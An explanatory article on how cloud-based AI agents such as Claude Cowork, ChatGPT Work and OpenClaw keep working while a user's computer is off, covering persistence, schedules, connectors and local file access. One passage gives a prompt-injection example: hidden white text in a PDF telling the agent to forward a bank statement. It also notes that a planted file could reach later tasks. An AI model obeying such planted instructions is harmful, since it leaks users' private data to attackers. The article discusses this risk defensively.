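# AI agents that keep working when your computer is off: persistence, local file access and security

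## What does it mean for an assistant to work while your computer is off?

An AI assistant can work while its user's computer is off only if the program that drives the task is running on another computer. For most people, that computer belongs to the provider. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work have both been able to keep writing a report or searching old email on the company's own machines after the user shuts the laptop. The user can check in from a phone or come back to a finished file. A smaller, more technical group runs an open-source program called OpenClaw on a computer of their own that they leave switched on.

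"Off" here loosely includes a closed lid, a sleeping machine, a dropped internet connection and a desktop app that somebody has quit. In each case, an assistant running on the laptop stops its task or stalls until the user returns.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that calls tools repeatedly until a task is finished. If a freelance photographer asks an agent to total last quarter's receipts and email the figure to her accountant, it does both, whereas a plain chatbot would explain how to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, describes its test agents as a model plus a "scaffold", a program that supplies the tools and manages the exchange between them and the model.

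The model on its own takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a folder, but it can produce a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "read the file receipt-14.pdf". A second program, the agent loop, carries out that request, adds the contents of the receipt to the conversation so far, and sends it all back to the model, which then produces the next tool call. Processing sixty receipts may take dozens of turns. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. For bigger jobs, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, Claude first draws up a plan and splits it into subtasks, some of which can run at the same time.

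Some tool calls run code. To add up the receipts, the model might write a small script, and a badly written script could overwrite the wedding pictures in the next folder. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach, prevents this by giving the script access only to the receipts. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a strong form of sandbox.

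Half of the photographer's receipts are in her email. She signs in to her mail account once and authorises the assistant to search it, and that authorised link to an online service is a connector. (OpenAI packages its links as "plugins"; OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) lists Slack, Google Drive, email and calendars among the services they reach.)

Now suppose one PDF, from a supplier she has never heard of, contains a line of white text on a white background with an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf. It can work because the loop gives the model the photographer's request and the supplier's PDF as parts of one long text, and the model may follow the instructions in the PDF. Anthropic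 checks its agent's browser actions against what the user asked for, but its *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says that the company's safeguards reduce the risk and "can't eliminate it".

### Four locations behind "local" and "cloud"

An agent has at least four parts, each with its own location: the model, the loop, the code that the agent runs, and the files. People speak of a "local agent" or a "cloud agent" as if these were all in one place.

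The model almost always runs in a data centre, even when everything else runs at home. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains how to run an agent on the user's own machine, but its prerequisites include an Anthropic API key, which gives a program access to Anthropic's hosted models. AMD's *Running OpenClaw Locally with Lemonade Server* is an exception, as it sets up the same agent with a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

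Whether a task continues after you close your laptop depends on where its loop runs. Here, a local agent is one whose loop runs on the user's own computer, wherever the model runs, and a cloud session is a task whose loop and code both run on the provider's computers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes both forms for one product. In a cloud session, the loop and code share a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In a local session, the loop runs directly on the user's device, while any code Claude writes runs in a Linux virtual machine on the same device. Because the two are separate, Cowork can still read files and fetch web pages if the virtual machine fails to start, but it can't run code.

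Files are the most scattered of the four. The photographer's originals may stay in a folder on her laptop while the finished spreadsheet is saved to her account with the provider, and her emailed receipts were never on the laptop.

A local agent that uses a hosted model already sends text to a data centre. When the loop on the laptop opens a receipt, it has to pass the contents to that model. The anonymous overview page *OpenClaw* describes the program as "local-first", with conversations and memory in plain files on the user's machine and no data leaving for a vendor's service. That is right about storage but wrong about the usual set-up as a whole. Localtonet's *How to Self Host OpenClaw* says that prompts, files and tool results may all travel to an outside model provider. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, as it stood at the start of December 2026, likewise warns that the company may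 store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. Switching from a local agent to a cloud session therefore moves the loop, the code and the saved results to the provider, in addition to the private text that was already leaving the machine.

### Five arrangements

Most products available in December 2026 fit one of five patterns. In the fourth row, a connected folder is a folder on the user's computer that the user has allowed the agent to read and change. The desktop connection is the link through the provider's desktop app that lets a cloud session reach that folder.

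| Arrangement | Model | Agent loop and code | Files | When the user's computer is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent (Claude Code in the desktop app; ChatGPT Work run locally) | Data centre | User's computer | User's computer | Work stops |
| Local agent steered from a phone (Claude's Dispatch; the Remote tab for Codex) | Data centre | User's computer | User's computer | Work stops, whatever the phone sends |
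| Cloud session with no link to the device (ChatGPT Work on web and mobile) | Data centre | Provider's computers | Uploads, results and connected online services | Work continues |
| Cloud session with a desktop connection (Cowork started in the desktop app) | Data centre | Provider's computers | As above, plus connected folders on the user's computer | Work continues without the connected folders |
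| Self-hosted agent on an always-on machine (OpenClaw) | Usually a data centre; the user's own hardware is possible | A second machine that the user runs or rents | That second machine | Work continues as long as the second machine is on |

When someone sends a task from a phone, the screen doesn't show whether it runs in a data centre or on their own computer. Dispatch, Anthropic's feature for handing tasks from a phone to a desktop, runs them on the user's computer. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* reports that the message goes through Anthropic's servers to a desktop component called the "sessions bridge", which starts an agent session there. The computer therefore has to be awake with the Claude app open, according to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, and anyone who wants the machine off needs a cloud session instead. Through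 Dispatch, the phone can start work on anything the desktop agent can reach, including programs that have no mobile version. The feature appears to be on its way out, since Anthropic has closed it to new users and keeps it in limited beta for existing ones.

OpenAI's counterpart began with Codex, its coding agent. The user pairs a phone with a computer by scanning a QR code. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026), files and credentials stay on the computer, while screenshots, terminal output and approval requests go to the phone as they arise. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* specifies that the computer must be awake, online and signed in to the same account as the phone. OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a setting that keeps the computer awake, and suggests adding an always-on Mac or a remote server for continuous access. The ChatGPT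 mobile app also opens Codex Cloud, which runs coding tasks on computers that OpenAI manages and keeps working while the user's own computer is asleep.

The vendors' wording has not always helped either. The day after ChatGPT Work came out, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of its cloud and desktop versions and described the company as "trying (unsuccessfully)" to clarify the product. Part of that explanation is now out of date. Cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app at launch, but by December they synced across web, mobile and desktop.

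According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, as of 20 November 2026, Cowork can access connected folders only in sessions that the user started on the desktop and in scheduled tasks, which are saved instructions that the agent carries out at set times. The photographer's session can therefore read the receipts folder if she starts the job on her desktop and follows it from her phone, but not if she starts it on her phone, even with the desktop app open at home. The third and fourth rows of the table can thus describe the same product on the same account, depending on where she starts the job.

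OpenClaw belongs in the last row only if its owner sets it up that way. It runs as a single continuous process, the Gateway, which connects the user's chat apps to the agent. It also has a heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check for things to do without being asked. On a laptop, all of this stops when the lid is closed, as Akamai points out in a post on moving OpenClaw to a cloud machine. Akamai sells cloud machines, but freeCodeCamp's guide also recommends using a laptop only for testing and an old desktop or small rented server for real use. If the owner chooses a rented server, the loop and the files are in someone else's data centre, though the owner still administers the server.

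### Why the closed lid became a problem

Whether an assistant can work while your computer is off matters little for a task that takes two minutes, and early consumer agents seldom lasted much longer than that. *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that when the site's reviewers tried Agent Mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser in 2025, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI pitched ChatGPT Work as able to stay with a project for hours.

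METR has the best measurements of the change behind that pitch. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

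The 27-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and METR explicitly says it does not mean that agents can run alone for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed (a figure chosen only for illustration), a 27-hour task would take an agent between five and six hours, which is still far longer than most people leave a laptop open and undisturbed.

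The exact number is also less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's time horizon is indirect evidence about office work. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work than on these clean, self-contained tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork use is outside software development, with business operations and content creation together making up roughly half of the total. According to Anthropic, people kept handing over bigger jobs that did not fit into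 one sitting, and the work stopped whenever the user stepped away. Anthropic has an incentive to emphasize this problem because it is announcing the fix, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) also reports that users had to keep Cowork open on the desktop.

### From the laptop to the data centre

The open-source version came first. According to Mazouchi's *OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger created the program, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025. It launched as OpenClaw in late January 2026. By May, 373,000 users had starred, or bookmarked, the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its security record worried many observers.

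Anthropic released Cowork the same month, on 12 January 2026 according to its *Release notes*, as a research preview for Max plan subscribers. It ran only on Macs, locally in a virtual machine. Anthropic added scheduled tasks on 25 February and control from a phone on 17 March. Both made it easier to be away from the computer, but the computer still had to be on. Cowork became generally available on macOS and Windows on 9 April, still through the desktop app.

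On 22 April, OpenAI instead introduced agents for teams that ran in the cloud from the start. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), they could "keep working even when you're not". OpenAI added remote control of Codex from a phone in mid-May.

On 7 July Anthropic began rolling out Cowork on web and mobile. Sessions ran on Anthropic's servers, and scheduled tasks didn't need a device to be online. On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which runs in the cloud on web and mobile and can also use local files and apps on the desktop. Individual Cowork subscribers could still choose to run tasks on their own computers until 6 October, when Anthropic removed that option. Every new Cowork task on an individual plan now runs in the cloud.

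## How does a task keep running after the laptop closes?

A cloud session keeps running after the user shuts the laptop because the agent loop is already on the provider's computers. It is harder to decide what to keep once the job is done, when the provider usually takes the machine away to avoid the cost of leaving it running. Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about which files, conversations and half-finished work to keep.

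### From request to result

Suppose the photographer connects her receipts folder in the desktop app and asks Cowork for last quarter's total. Anthropic creates a sandbox for that one session and saves the session to her account, so she can open the session on her phone to watch progress, answer a question or change the instructions, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. If she shuts the laptop halfway through, the loop continues with the receipts it has already read and the ones in her email, but it can't open any more from the folder until the desktop app is back online. The finished spreadsheet appears in the session, where she can preview and download it. When the session ends, Anthropic destroys the sandbox.

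Since the loop sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, a new machine with a saved copy of it can continue from the same point. But the copy doesn't include programs that were still running or files the agent wrote to the old machine's disk.

According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic reclaims a cloud session's virtual machine after a period without activity. If the user reopens the session, a new machine starts with the conversation history restored. Any commands that were still running have stopped, as have any subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job. Timers set inside the session are also lost. Claude gets a list of the stopped commands and subagents, and the user can ask it to run them again.

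Ascend's *Claude Code Cloud Architecture* (2026), a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April documentation, puts the inactivity period at roughly 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough for a task that is making progress, but a session also counts as inactive while it waits for the user to approve a connector's action. Somebody who starts a job on Friday evening and doesn't check their phone until Monday could find that the job stopped at the first approval request and the machine is gone, though they could still resume the conversation.

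Very long sessions also lose detail even while the computer stays on. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary. The user can still scroll up and read the originals, but the model works from the summary. By the fifth hour, it may have only a paraphrase of an instruction given in the first ten minutes.

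### Temporary sandboxes and persistent workspaces

Cowork keeps the files Claude delivers, but any other working files are gone when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. To total the photographer's receipts, Claude might write a script that matches each one to a line in the bank statement, and a table that tidies up the suppliers' names. If Claude delivers only the finished spreadsheet, the script and the table are lost. When she wants the next quarter done the same way, Claude has to write new ones, which may sort a few expenses differently. She can prevent this by asking for both files along with the spreadsheet.

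Some context reaches the next session by other routes. Cloud sessions share a memory with ordinary chats, so a preference she mentions in one can carry over to the other. She can switch this memory off for a single task, but only before she sends the first message. Local sessions don't use it. She can also group related work in a project, whose stored material Claude reads as background. Anthropic says Cowork won't change a project's contents, so she has to add last quarter's script herself.

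OpenAI has built ChatGPT Work around a persistent workspace. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space, gives the fullest public description. Shlok, an outsider, reconstructed the design by probing the product from the inside for several days with help from OpenAI's Codex, about three weeks after the July launch. Some of his findings, such as how much memory the machine has, are easy to read directly from the running machine. His account of what OpenAI does behind that machine relies more on inference.

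He found that each task runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts fast. Pro subscribers got 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk, while those on the cheaper Plus plan got 14 GB of memory. (Ascend's notes list 4 processors, 16 GB of memory and a 30 GB disk for Claude Code's cloud machines in April.) These specifications are roughly those of a decent laptop, so they are more than enough for receipts but leave little room for a season of raw wedding photographs.

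The microVM is disposable. OpenAI copies the workspace to permanent storage and restores it onto a fresh microVM when the user comes back, so the agent finds its folders as it left them. Every task has its own scratch folder, where the agent can install software, write scripts and keep databases. If the photographer returns to the same chat in January, the script from last quarter is still there.

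A new chat is another matter. Shlok found that continuity between tasks runs mostly through ChatGPT's own services and much less through the disk:

- The Library is the store for finished and uploaded files. Uploads go there automatically, while files that the agent creates go there when the user asks, and sometimes without a request. The agent can reach the Library only through special tools.
- Past conversations sit in a separate service, which the agent can search for relevant excerpts. Each new task also starts with a short summary of recent ones.
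- Memory is a running profile of the user that ChatGPT writes and updates in the background. The agent receives it at the start of a task and can't edit it.

An uploaded file therefore exists as two copies that don't synchronise, one in the task's scratch folder and one in the Library. If the photographer uploads a price list in one task and later corrects the Library version from another, the first task will still use the old prices when she reopens it, possibly without any on-screen warning.

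Shlok guesses that OpenAI split the system up this way partly to reuse what ChatGPT already had, and partly for safety. He contrasts this design with OpenClaw, whose agent can rearrange anything on its computer.

Tasks are less isolated from each other than this suggests. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, tested the same folders about a month later and found 171 of them, left over from earlier chats and all still readable. When he ran several tasks at once, a change to a file in one appeared instantly in the others. Running programs stayed separate, and one task could not reach a web server he had started in another.

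Both writers agree that one task can access another's files. Shlok stresses that the agent won't look in other tasks' folders unless the user tells it to, and he describes a workspace that OpenAI restores onto each machine. The instant updates Willison saw look more like a single live disk shared by all running tasks, since a copy made at the start of each task would not update instantly. OpenAI may attach the same stored disk to every machine, which would fit both accounts, or it may have changed the design during August. Neither writer found a barrier between tasks in the file system, so keeping their files separate depends on how the agent normally behaves. A user running two tasks on similarly named files therefore has some reason to be careful. A planted file could also reach a later task, which matters for the attacks described below.

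Shlok found no stated policy on how long scratch folders last, so anything worth keeping belongs in the Library or on the user's own disk. Much the same advice applies to Cowork users.

### Runs that nobody starts by hand

The agents described so far start when a person types a request. An agent that works while its user is asleep often also has to start by itself, triggered by a schedule, an event in a connected service, or a heartbeat. These triggers differ in how much context each run has from earlier runs.

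The simplest way to keep a task running after the laptop closes is to schedule it. In Cowork, the user saves a prompt and picks a frequency such as hourly, daily or weekly. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, each run opens as a new session with its own sandbox and can use the user's connectors and the files saved to the account. ChatGPT's ordinary scheduled tasks work similarly, with each run starting a fresh task from the saved prompt.

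Starting fresh each time is fine for a morning briefing, but it is a nuisance for a job like "tell me which invoices have become overdue since last week", because the new run has no working files from last week to compare against. One solution is to keep a record outside the agent. Anthropic suggests a nightly job for programmers in which Claude reads newly reported issues, labels them and assigns each to a colleague. The labels stay in the issue tracker, so the next night's run can check which issues are already labelled. The photographer could do the same with a spreadsheet in her online storage that each run reads at the start and updates at the end.

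OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks, which check for a change, can use information from earlier runs, and stop when they meet a condition set by the user. One of its examples is "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT notifies the user by push notification or email. A check in ordinary Chat can use part of the plan's allowance even if it finds nothing, because the model still has to run.

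Event-triggered tasks run when something happens rather than at a set time. ChatGPT Work can start one when a new Gmail message arrives, when somebody posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a pull request, a proposed change to code on GitHub. The user sets the event, a condition and a prompt, so the photographer could have every email from her accountant trigger a search for whatever document the accountant requests. OpenAI caps these runs at 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. The daily cap adds no further restriction, because 30 runs an hour for 24 hours is 720. Several events may share one run.

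Cowork's scheduled tasks offer only the built-in timings. For event triggers, Anthropic's users need Claude Code, where a cloud task can start at a set time, on a GitHub event, or when another program sends a request to the task's own web address. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* called these tasks "routines", a name that still appears in places. Each GitHub event normally opens a new session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two separate runs with no shared context. GitHub events beyond the hourly cap are lost.

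With Claude Code's "auto-fix" feature, one session follows a single pull request and keeps its context as it responds to reviewers' comments and failed automated tests. The session relies on event notices from GitHub, which sends none when a change elsewhere in the project creates a conflict with the pull request, so Claude doesn't react to the conflict until the user opens the session and asks.

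"Heartbeat" means different things in OpenClaw and ChatGPT. In OpenClaw, it is the half-hourly check for things to do. In ChatGPT, Shlok found a narrower meaning: a scheduled task that resumes an existing conversation with its context intact, which suits jobs such as periodically checking whether a long upload has finished. When he tested it, this worked in the desktop app but was not available in Work on the web.

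OpenAI's closest match to OpenClaw's heartbeat is Dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. In July, ChatGPT Work could suggest tasks based on the user's calendar and email, but did nothing until the user accepted one. A Dot goes further by searching its owner's connected apps for ways to help when it has no assigned task (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). During those searches, it can read from the apps but can't send messages or change anything. One early tester's agent noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

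This kind of initiative is expensive because the model has to keep looking even when there is nothing to find. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the computing cost as one reason for offering Dots only to Pro subscribers at first. OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December and credited more efficient models.

### How unattended runs fail quietly

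A scheduled task can stop without anybody noticing. ChatGPT pauses a task if it needs an approval, if it has been inactive, or if the user archives or deletes its chat, which is easy to do by accident when clearing out old chats. Claude Code's cloud tasks need a working GitHub connection. If the connection expires, they skip their runs for up to 72 hours and then turn off, and the user has to reconnect and turn them back on.

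A green tick in Claude Code's run history means that the session ended without a reported failure. Anthropic warns that it doesn't show whether Claude finished the job. A nightly task that couldn't reach a website it needed may be marked as successful every night, and only the transcript would show the problem.

### When a schedule still depends on the laptop

A task that needs files on the laptop still depends on the laptop, even if the loop runs in the cloud. When a Cowork user picks a folder for a scheduled task, a setting called "Require this computer" turns on, and the task then runs only while the computer is awake with the Claude app open. A session that is already under way is less restricted and keeps going without the folder. If a user wants a scheduled task to sort receipts at 3 a.m. with the lid closed, the receipts have to be in online storage or in the user's Claude account.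 OpenAI similarly advises users to choose the cloud if a task needs only connected services, and to leave the computer on with the app running if it needs local files.

According to Anthropic, the Claude Code desktop app checks the schedule for local tasks once a minute while it is open, and skips any run that comes due while the computer is asleep. When the computer wakes or the app next starts, the app looks back over the previous seven days and starts one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed. A daily task that missed six days therefore runs only once.

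If a laptop is asleep all day, the catch-up run for a 9 a.m. task may not start until 11 p.m., and a briefing on "today's meetings" will then cover meetings that are already over. Anthropic recommends putting a time limit in the prompt, such as telling Claude to skip the job after 5 p.m. The app also has a setting that keeps an idle computer awake, but closing the lid still puts a laptop to sleep.

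Moving a task to the cloud partway through is mostly impossible. A Cowork session stays where it started, and in late July Shlok found no way to transfer a local ChatGPT Work task. Claude Code's desktop app is an exception, with a "Continue in cloud" command for local sessions. From the terminal, the text window in which many programmers use Claude Code, the user can only start a new cloud session. That session normally copies the project from GitHub, so it won't include work that exists only on the laptop unless the user uploads it first.

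### How the other cloud agents compare

Programmers had cloud agents before office workers did, and programming suits disposable machines well. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code cloud session copies the project from GitHub onto a new virtual machine, sets the network rules, does the work and sends the result back to GitHub as a branch, a separate version that a person can review before merging it. GitHub serves the same purpose as the Library in ChatGPT Work. Anything in the project carries over to the next session, but the programmer's personal settings stay on their own computer, according to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

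Codex Cloud, OpenAI's equivalent, requires the user to create and publish an "environment" (a saved set-up for the project) on the desktop or the web before starting a task from a phone. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, which covers an earlier design from spring 2026, describes a container (a lighter kind of sandbox than a virtual machine) with the project already loaded. OpenAI saved the container's state so that follow-up requests would start faster. OpenAI still runs an older version, called "Codex Cloud (Legacy)", for some code reviews and integrations, so a user who searches for help may find instructions for the wrong version.

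Microsoft and Meta have entered the same market. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with Anthropic and made it generally available in June, according to i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker*. The article describes Copilot Cowork, ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork each as "a persistent cloud agent". Claude Cowork's conversations do persist, but the description is misleading about its machines, which Anthropic destroys after every session. Meta's Muse, released in the United States on 8 September, runs on a dedicated cloud computer, as Dots do. Riley reports that most uses of Muse are free.

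| Product | Computer that does the work | What is left for the next run | Ways to start without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | A temporary sandbox for each session | Conversation, delivered files, memory shared with chat | Schedule |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | Fresh microVMs with a restored workspace | Conversation, scratch folders, Library files, memory profile | Schedule; Gmail, Slack and GitHub events |
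| Claude Code in the cloud | A fresh virtual machine, reclaimed when idle | Conversation, code sent to GitHub | Schedule; GitHub events; requests from other programs |
| Dots | A cloud computer for each agent | Preferences learned from feedback, context shared across apps | Looks for work unasked |
| OpenClaw | A machine that the owner keeps on | Everything on that machine's disk | Heartbeat |

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser adds one more kind of leftover, since it stays signed in to websites from one task to the next.

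## How does a cloud-run task reach the files and apps on your computer?

A cloud session has no direct access to the user's computer. In Claude Cowork, it can read or change local files through the desktop app, which must be open on that computer. ChatGPT Work's cloud tasks can't open local files, so the user has to upload them or run the task locally. When the computer is off, an agent can reach only what is already on remote servers, such as email, online storage and websites that accept a browser running in a data centre.

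### The desktop connection

Suppose the photographer's Cowork session needs a receipt from the connected folder on her laptop. Reading it takes four steps:

1. The model produces a tool call to read receipt-14.pdf.
2. Anthropic's servers pass the request to the Claude app on her laptop.
3. The app opens the file only if it is in a connected folder and her permission settings allow the action.
4. A copy of that one file goes up to the cloud session.

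The request has to go through the app because the sandbox can't contact the laptop directly. Anthropic blocks the sandbox from private and internal network addresses, which devices on a home or office network use. The app also saves new or changed files to the connected folder. Claude needs explicit permission to permanently delete anything.

Until October, individual subscribers could avoid this detour by running Cowork on their laptops. Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explained the change by writing that people liked the results but disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and slowed their computers (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

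Your computer has to upload the files to the cloud, and Anthropic warns that this may be slower for very large files or a large number of them. At an illustrative upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sixty half-megabyte receipts would take about 12 seconds to send, while two gigabytes of raw photographs would take more than 13 minutes.

This route works only while the desktop app is open and online, and only for scheduled tasks and sessions started on the desktop. If the photographer quits the app before Claude has saved the spreadsheet in her folder, she has to download it from the session and put it there herself.

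People with work laptops have another reason to be careful about which folders they connect. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that connecting a folder on an employer's computer makes it reachable from a cloud session, and that Anthropic's servers process any file Claude opens. An employee may think of the folder as local because it never moved. Companies can choose to run Cowork locally. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans.

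### ChatGPT Work's separate local mode

Users of OpenAI's desktop app choose whether a task runs in the cloud or on their computer, while the web and mobile versions offer only the cloud. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users to keep "Work locally" selected when a task needs apps or files on the computer, which means they can't close the lid while it runs.

A Cowork session can have access to the receipts folder for its first hour and lose it for the second, which is convenient if Claude has finished with the folder by then. ChatGPT Work is less flexible but more predictable. Its cloud tasks never have access to the folder, so the photographer learns when she sets up the job that she has to upload the receipts.

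Some employees won't see the choice between cloud and local work, because OpenAI lets administrators turn each on or off separately.

### Uploads and connectors

Uploading a file is the simplest way to make it available with the laptop off. It also protects the original, since the agent works on a copy. But the copy won't include receipts that arrive after the upload, so uploads are a poor fit for a job that repeats every week.

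According to OpenAI, a scheduled ChatGPT task created in a project also can't access the files that the user uploaded to or stored in that project. A repeated job therefore can't read a price list kept there, even if every run needs it.

Connectors suit repeated work better because each run can read the current version of a document or search the latest email. They work even when all your devices are off. When Claude searches the photographer's Gmail, Anthropic's servers contact Google's without going through her laptop. Claude can reach whatever she can open with her Google account.

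According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read Gmail messages, write drafts, and send, reply to or forward email. In Google Drive, it can read spreadsheets, PDFs, images and Microsoft Office files, and save new files. Editing an existing Google spreadsheet requires a separate Sheets connector. By default, Claude asks before it sends email or shares, moves or bins a file, except in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces most of these requests.

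The connectors also have gaps that could affect an expense report:

- Claude can't open a Gmail attachment larger than about 12 MB. A supplier's invoice will rarely be that big, but a PDF of scanned pages might be.
- When Claude reads a document in Drive, it extracts the text and ignores any embedded images. If the photographer pastes a photo of a taxi receipt into a Google Doc, Claude sees only the text around it. She can avoid this by saving the photo as a separate image file.
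- For a very large file in Drive, Claude may receive only part of the content, according to Anthropic. If the user picks a Google document or spreadsheet by hand and it exceeds Google's export limit of about 10 MB, Claude gets the name and details but none of the content.

These limits change quickly. The trade site Cloud Wars described an earlier version of the Gmail connector that could read details about attachments but not their contents. That version could have found an email with the subject "Your invoice" but could not have read the amount in the attached invoice.

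OpenAI's plugins cover much of the same ground, but the user has to know which ones to install. Shlok counted more than 1,000 in the directory in late July. He found that ChatGPT Work used installed plugins well but never suggested installing others. When he asked it to find flights and hotels, it searched the web and ignored several travel plugins he hadn't installed. It didn't offer Expedia's plugin even when he mentioned Expedia by name. Someone who forgets to connect an accounting service may therefore get an answer based on other sources, without being told that a better source was available.

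### Programs that exist only on the laptop

Connectors can't reach a program that keeps its data on the user's own computer, such as an old bookkeeping package. Cowork can reach such a program through a local tool server or by controlling the screen, but both methods require the computer to be awake and the Claude app to be open.

A local tool server is a small program on the user's computer that gives an agent tools for a particular job, such as looking up an entry in the bookkeeping package. Many follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so Anthropic's settings call them "local MCP servers". The cloud session uses them through the desktop app rather than running them in the cloud sandbox.

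Claude's own file tools can reach only connected folders, but local tool servers don't have that limit. Anthropic warns that these servers have the same permissions as any other program on the computer, so a badly written one could expose files that the user never connected. Companies can turn off local tool servers on the computers they manage, which leaves cloud sessions with only the folder-limited file tools.

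If no connector or tool fits the job, Claude can take screenshots of the user's desktop, click and type. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes this as the last choice, after connectors and the browser. Fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while using the Slack window takes much longer and produces more errors. On recent versions of macOS, Claude can work in background windows while the user does something else.

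Claude asks before it uses each application, and Anthropic blocks some, such as trading and cryptocurrency apps, by default. These permissions are weaker than folder permissions because no sandbox separates Claude from the programs on the screen. If Claude clicks a link in an email program it has permission to use, the link may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening.

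Anthropic strongly advises against using screen control to manage financial accounts. For an expense report, it is safer to export the entries from the bookkeeping software to the connected folder.

Anthropic offers screen control in beta to individual subscribers. Its help page still says that Team and Enterprise customers don't have it, but the company now describes a gradual rollout to them. In ChatGPT Work, screen control is part of local mode. In one of OpenAI's examples, it finds the over-budget categories in a spreadsheet open in Apple's Numbers.

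### Websites that need a login

Some suppliers leave invoices in an online account instead of emailing them. If the supplier has no connector, the agent needs a browser that can sign in. Anthropic puts this browser on the user's computer, while OpenAI also offers one in the cloud.

Cowork's built-in browser is part of the desktop app, so it is unavailable when the laptop is asleep. Users can sign in to sites there directly or import cookies, the data that lets a website recognise a browser that has already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site in the import list is selected by default. Banking and email sites are labelled and listed first, and users must deselect them to keep those logins from Claude. Later Cowork sessions on the same computer can use any login in this browser.

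Tasks that the user starts on a phone can also use the browser as long as the desktop app is online, but they can't use connected folders. The photographer could therefore use her phone on a train to start a task that signs in to a supplier's website through her laptop at home, but the task couldn't open a receipt stored on that laptop.

Cowork can also use the user's regular Chrome browser through an extension. Anthropic's help pages conflict on whether the desktop app has to be open for this. The guide to the built-in browser says it doesn't for tasks started on the web or a phone, while the general guide to Cowork says it does. Leaving the app open is safest.

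ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's data centre and keeps working when the user's laptop and phone are both off. It doesn't have the passwords, cookies or open tabs from the user's own browser. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026, having previously said that the browser would not sign in anywhere. (Shlok had already managed to sign in to Google with it in late July.)

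When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses and a second model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then types the password and any security code into the form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says these details go straight to the cloud browser, the main model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the browser keeps the signed-in session and reuses it in later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie behind such a session can give access to an account without the password or second factor. The user can delete the session under "Cloud browser" in ChatGPT's settings, which signs the browser out of the site.

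Shlok found that OpenAI also copies a small record of browser permissions onto the agent's machine along with the workspace. The record lists the sites where the agent may act and whether it may move files to or from them. Some entries apply to every conversation and others to just one. The agent can read this record but can't see the browser's saved profile or logins. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new site, so an overnight task that needs an unfamiliar supplier's website may still be waiting for an answer in the morning. The user can approve individual sites in advance.

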